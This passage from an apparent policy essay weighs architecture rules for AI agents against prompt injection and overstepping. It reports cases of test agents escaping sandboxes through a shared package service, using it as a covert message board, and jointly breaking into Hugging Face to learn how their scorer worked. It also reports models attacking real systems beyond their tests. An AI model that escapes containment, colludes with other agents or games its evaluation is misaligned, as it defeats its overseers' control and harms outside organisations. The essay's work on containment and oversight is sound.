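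These restrictions might interfere less with an architecture inspection. An inspector can determine whether the reader can call the sending tool from settings and tests, without relying on conversations. The answer also reveals little that would help a competitor, so a vendor would have less reason to redact it. But both companies let assessors in voluntarily and negotiated the terms. A regulator would need a legal right of entry, especially for vendors with something to hide.

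### Is architecture easier to verify than behaviour?

An architecture rule is appealing partly because inspectors can check permissions more reliably than they can predict what a model will do. This is true of the reader's permissions. A conformance test gives a repeatable result that still holds if the model is later changed. Attack tests can't give such a result for a model's resistance to persuasion, however many are run.

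The main objection is that safety depends on the whole deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The paper is about AI companies' own use of their models, but its argument also applies to the email assistant. Even if the vendor ships a compliant product, the customer can undo the protection by granting one permission on the mail server or letting a manager approve everything.

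This objection limits what a product certificate can guarantee, but the advantage over behavioural testing remains. The regulator could certify the vendor's software with its default settings and hold each customer responsible for the settings it changes. It could also require the controller to compare *T*(*c*) with *S* every time someone adds a tool or permission, and to shut the reader down if the two overlap. This would catch the mail server's new permission within moments if the controller has access to the server's settings. It would catch the calendar tool only if someone had listed it among the tools that send data out.

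## Whether an architecture rule would survive more capable models

An inspector can confirm that part of an agent has no access to a tool, but a stronger model may later find another way to get the same result. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the architectures that a regulator might require were designed to guard against outsiders tricking an agent, but no outsider had tricked these agents.

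### Deceived agents and agents that overstep

The stranger who hid an instruction in the delivery notice wanted to use the manager's email assistant to get a contract. Such an attack has to arrive as untrusted content, so Dual LLM, CaMeL and similar designs control where that content can go. They treat both the user's request and the model that turns it into a plan as trusted.

Suppose that nobody attacks the assistant. The manager asks it to get the auditor's approval of the accounts by Friday. The planning model's plan is that if the auditor hasn't replied by Thursday, the assistant will write to the auditor's employer in the manager's name and attach several confidential contracts to show that the matter is urgent. The manager never authorised this and would be horrified. But the plan has control-flow integrity, because the model made it before reading any messages. If the model also supplied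 the employer's address, the address would normally count as trusted too.

Some protections work against both threats, and others against only one.

| Measure | Against a stranger's hidden instruction | Against an agent that oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping untrusted text away from the planner | Prevents most hijacking | Has little effect, because the planner chose the action |
| Labels that record where data came from | Block an address that a stranger supplied | Can keep secrets from unauthorised readers, but don't question the planner's own choices |
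| Removing tools the task doesn't need | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, unless the agent finds a substitute |
| Software checks on every tool call | Work however persuasive the text is | Work unless the agent finds a flaw in the software |
| A person's approval | Helps if the person reads the request carefully | Helps if the agent also describes the action honestly |

An agent that can only fill in the recipient and text of an email has few chances to find a substitute or a flaw. The agents in the July test had many more because they could write and run their own programs.

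### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used the service as a message board.

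In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Two of the researchers were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned the others hundreds of tasks. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some details are uncertain because the researchers had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable.

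The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found them. The researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

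The two kinds of threat overlapped during the attack. Some agents noted that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. That message was untrusted content, like the stranger's email. A design that treated other agents' messages as data might have kept some agents from joining, but it wouldn't have stopped those that started the attack.

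According to its technical report, OpenAI missed several warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and one team noticed some of this activity that month. In late June, staff who responded to an alert decided that the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the package service after an outage in early July and unintentionally erased the agents' message board, but they set up a new one within days. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The company had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

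### Which rule would have prevented it

The rules now being written for agents mostly cover products that companies sell or governments buy. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, and the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. A binding rule would have applied to that model only if it explicitly covered internal tests, as the voluntary practices that US agencies published in October do.

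If Meta's Rule of Two had applied, the test would have complied on paper, because the agents were supposed to have no access to sensitive systems and no way to communicate with the outside. The test might also have met the draft rule for email assistants, which bars any component that reads untrusted content from calling a tool that sends data out. The package service was there to download software, so an inspector could easily have left it off the list of tools that send data. Separating reading from acting wouldn't have helped much either, because the agents that began the attack weren't following a stranger's instructions.

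A containment rule would have come closest. It might read: "Code written by a model shall run where it has no route, direct or through another service, to the internet or to other agents." OpenAI has since adopted a similar practice for its riskiest work. It runs the code in virtual machines, surrounds them with two independent layers of network controls, and prohibits even indirect internet access, apart from a controlled cache of web content that some tasks need.

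If OpenAI had given each agent its own offline copy of the packages, the agents would have had no shared message board and no service to connect them to the internet. That would probably have prevented this break-in, but it might not prevent the next one. At least two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to go online directly, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it got out only through the package service.

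OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The test environment had open internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it, so the models hadn't escaped from anything. Their prompt had told them they had no internet access. An inspector could have discovered the connection within minutes by trying to open a website from the test machine.

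Of the three models involved, the oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos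 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A containment rule would have prevented the original incident only by forbidding the open connection or limiting it to approved addresses.

### Flaws in the enforcing software

Critics could use the July break-in to argue against any architecture rule:

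1. A required architecture protects people only while the software that enforces it works.
2. That software has flaws that nobody has found yet.
3. Stronger models can find and exploit more of those flaws.
4. Customers who know that a product complies will take fewer precautions of their own.

If all four premises are true, a mandate will give people more false assurance as models improve.

The third premise is well supported. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

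The second is less certain, because the software that does the enforcing varies in size. The package service was a large commercial product, and Wijk and colleagues understand that it wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. A gate that only compares an email's recipient with a list can be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and perhaps even to prove correct, as researchers did with the seL4 kernel.

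A regulator can also require more than one barrier. If two barriers fail independently, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the chance that both fail is

*q*₁ × *q*₂

If two independent controls each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use, the chance that both do is only 0.25%. But if both let traffic through to the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat them together. OpenAI concludes that companies should never assume that any single control is fully robust. It recommends overlapping, independent controls, and says companies should keep attacking them with their own AI agents to check that they still work.

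The fourth premise is a guess about how customers behave. It could well be right, since English builders trusted a fire rating that didn't cover the most dangerous part of a wall. A regulator could reduce false assurance by putting an expiry date on each certificate and listing what the inspectors tested. The risk of false assurance is a reason not to rely on architecture alone, but it doesn't justify leaving an agent with no enforced limits, which would make a capable model's work even easier.

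Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Developers will also have to make models less inclined to break out. There is some evidence that they can do this while the models' hacking skills improve. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding vulnerabilities but was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

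### Models that resist prompt injection

A second argument starts from the opposite expectation, that better models will make the required architecture unnecessary:

1. Separating an agent's parts makes it slower or less useful.
2. The benefit of separation is the successful attacks it prevents.
3. New models resist prompt injection so well that few attacks would succeed anyway.

If more capable models made harm unlikely enough without the required architecture, the rule's burden would outweigh the harm it prevented, and regulators might take years to repeal it. Under Learned Hand's formula for negligence, a precaution is worth taking only if its burden is less than the chance of harm without it multiplied by the severity of that harm.

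Models have become better at resisting attacks. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI's September system card describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. This is encouraging, but better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show that a model will resist instructions hidden in someone else's email.

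Resistance also varies with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections placed directly in a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but that they worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, the routes an attacker would use against the email assistant.

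Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 55% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent. At 17.8% each, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, yet all 200 attempts failed against Opus 4.6 in about a fifth of cases. Still, an assistant that reads thousands of strangers' messages needs a very low failure rate.

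The possible losses may also grow. The improvement from 2.09% to 0.41% is about fivefold, so expected losses would stay the same if customers gave the agent access to five times as much money. People will probably trust stronger agents with more. Meanwhile, the trade-off for protection is shrinking, since the strongest models lose the least usefulness under CaMeL.

Better resistance can also make lighter architectures possible. Twin Agent, for example, relies on strong models being hard to hijack with a short hint.

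The argument is strongest for agents that can't do much damage. A regulator could reasonably let a very resistant model work without separation in an assistant that summarises public web pages, but not in one that pays invoices. Even a model that ignores every stranger's instruction may overstep on its own, as the auditor example shows.

### Agents that write and run code

The third argument concerns general-purpose agents, especially those that program:

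1. The strictest patterns don't suit an agent that writes and runs code, because it has to read each result before it can choose its next step.
2. Agents of this kind are among the most useful on the market.
3. A rule that requires those patterns must therefore either ban such agents or exempt them.

A ban would remove some of the best products from the market. But if regulators granted many exemptions, developers might stop taking the rule seriously, much as many defence projects ignored the Ada requirement.

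Twin Agent partly answers this, because the half that runs commands can still try something, see it fail and try again. But in the programming version, Hu and colleagues hide only the bug report from that half and let it read the project's code and the output of its commands directly. Real projects contain libraries and comments written by strangers, so an instruction hidden there could reach that half without passing through a hint.

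A regulator could instead leave the agent's planning alone and control where its code runs. Suppose the manager's company uses a coding agent to fix its invoicing program. The agent could work freely in a temporary virtual machine that contained a copy of the program but no passwords or customer data. A programmer would then review the changed code before the company used it. The rule would apply only where something enters or leaves the machine, so the agent would keep most of its flexibility. This wouldn't work for every job, because some faults appear only in the live system and an agent needs real access to investigate them there.

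Exempting general-purpose agents would also be a mistake because it would exclude the agents best able to defeat weak controls from the rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, could write and run any code.

### Keeping a rule current

Legislators can put a general duty in the statute and let a technical body write the detailed standard. After the July break-in, such a body could have added a requirement to treat any service that two agents share as a link between them, without waiting for a new law. Delegating the details reduces public control, and the companies that can spare the most engineers tend to have the most influence on standards committees. The process can also be slow, as with Europe's overdue cybersecurity standard. The statute could let the body make temporary changes immediately after an incident and consult the public later.

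A sunset date makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. Supporters of separation would then have to show every few years that it still prevents enough attacks to justify its cost. But a good rule might lapse because legislators were busy, and developers who expected it to lapse might put off redesigning their products. The right interval is also hard to choose. Anthropic documented Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so even a two-year rule would outlast many models. It would be safer to let the approval of each design expire and keep the underlying duty in force.

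An equivalence route, like the one in US building codes, could allow even an undivided agent if its model were exceptionally resistant to attacks. But inspectors could then no longer just check permissions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, a developer would have to run about 30,000 independent attacks and see none succeed. Each approval would also have to be temporary, because attackers adapt. Tests for overstepping are even harder to design. The July agents misbehaved mostly when they had impossible tasks and a great deal of time, and an ordinary test might include neither.

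Regulators could also impose stricter requirements on agents with broader permissions. OpenAI has instead tied one of its new rules to capability, and now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains the model by reinforcement learning or tests it with tools. A company can apply such a threshold to its own models, but a law would need an agreed way to compare models from different companies, and most new products might soon exceed the threshold. Capability is also a poor guide to how well a product is protected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards.

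Tiers based on permissions might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Read public material and answer its user | No required architecture |
| Read private data or make changes within one account | Least privilege and a log of tool calls |
| Read strangers' text, open private files and send data or money out | Privilege separation or an approved equivalent |
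| Run code that it has written | Two independent barriers around the code, plus monitoring |

The manager's email assistant would belong in the third tier whichever model it used. The vendor could move it to the second tier by removing the tool that sends mail.

Inspectors can check permissions more easily than capabilities, but these tiers don't reflect that a stronger model can do more with the same permission. Downloading packages is routine in programming, yet OpenAI's agents used it to get onto the internet. The table allows for this by putting every agent that runs its own code in the top tier. That tier would also include many ordinary coding assistants, whose makers would have to pay for the extra barriers and monitoring.
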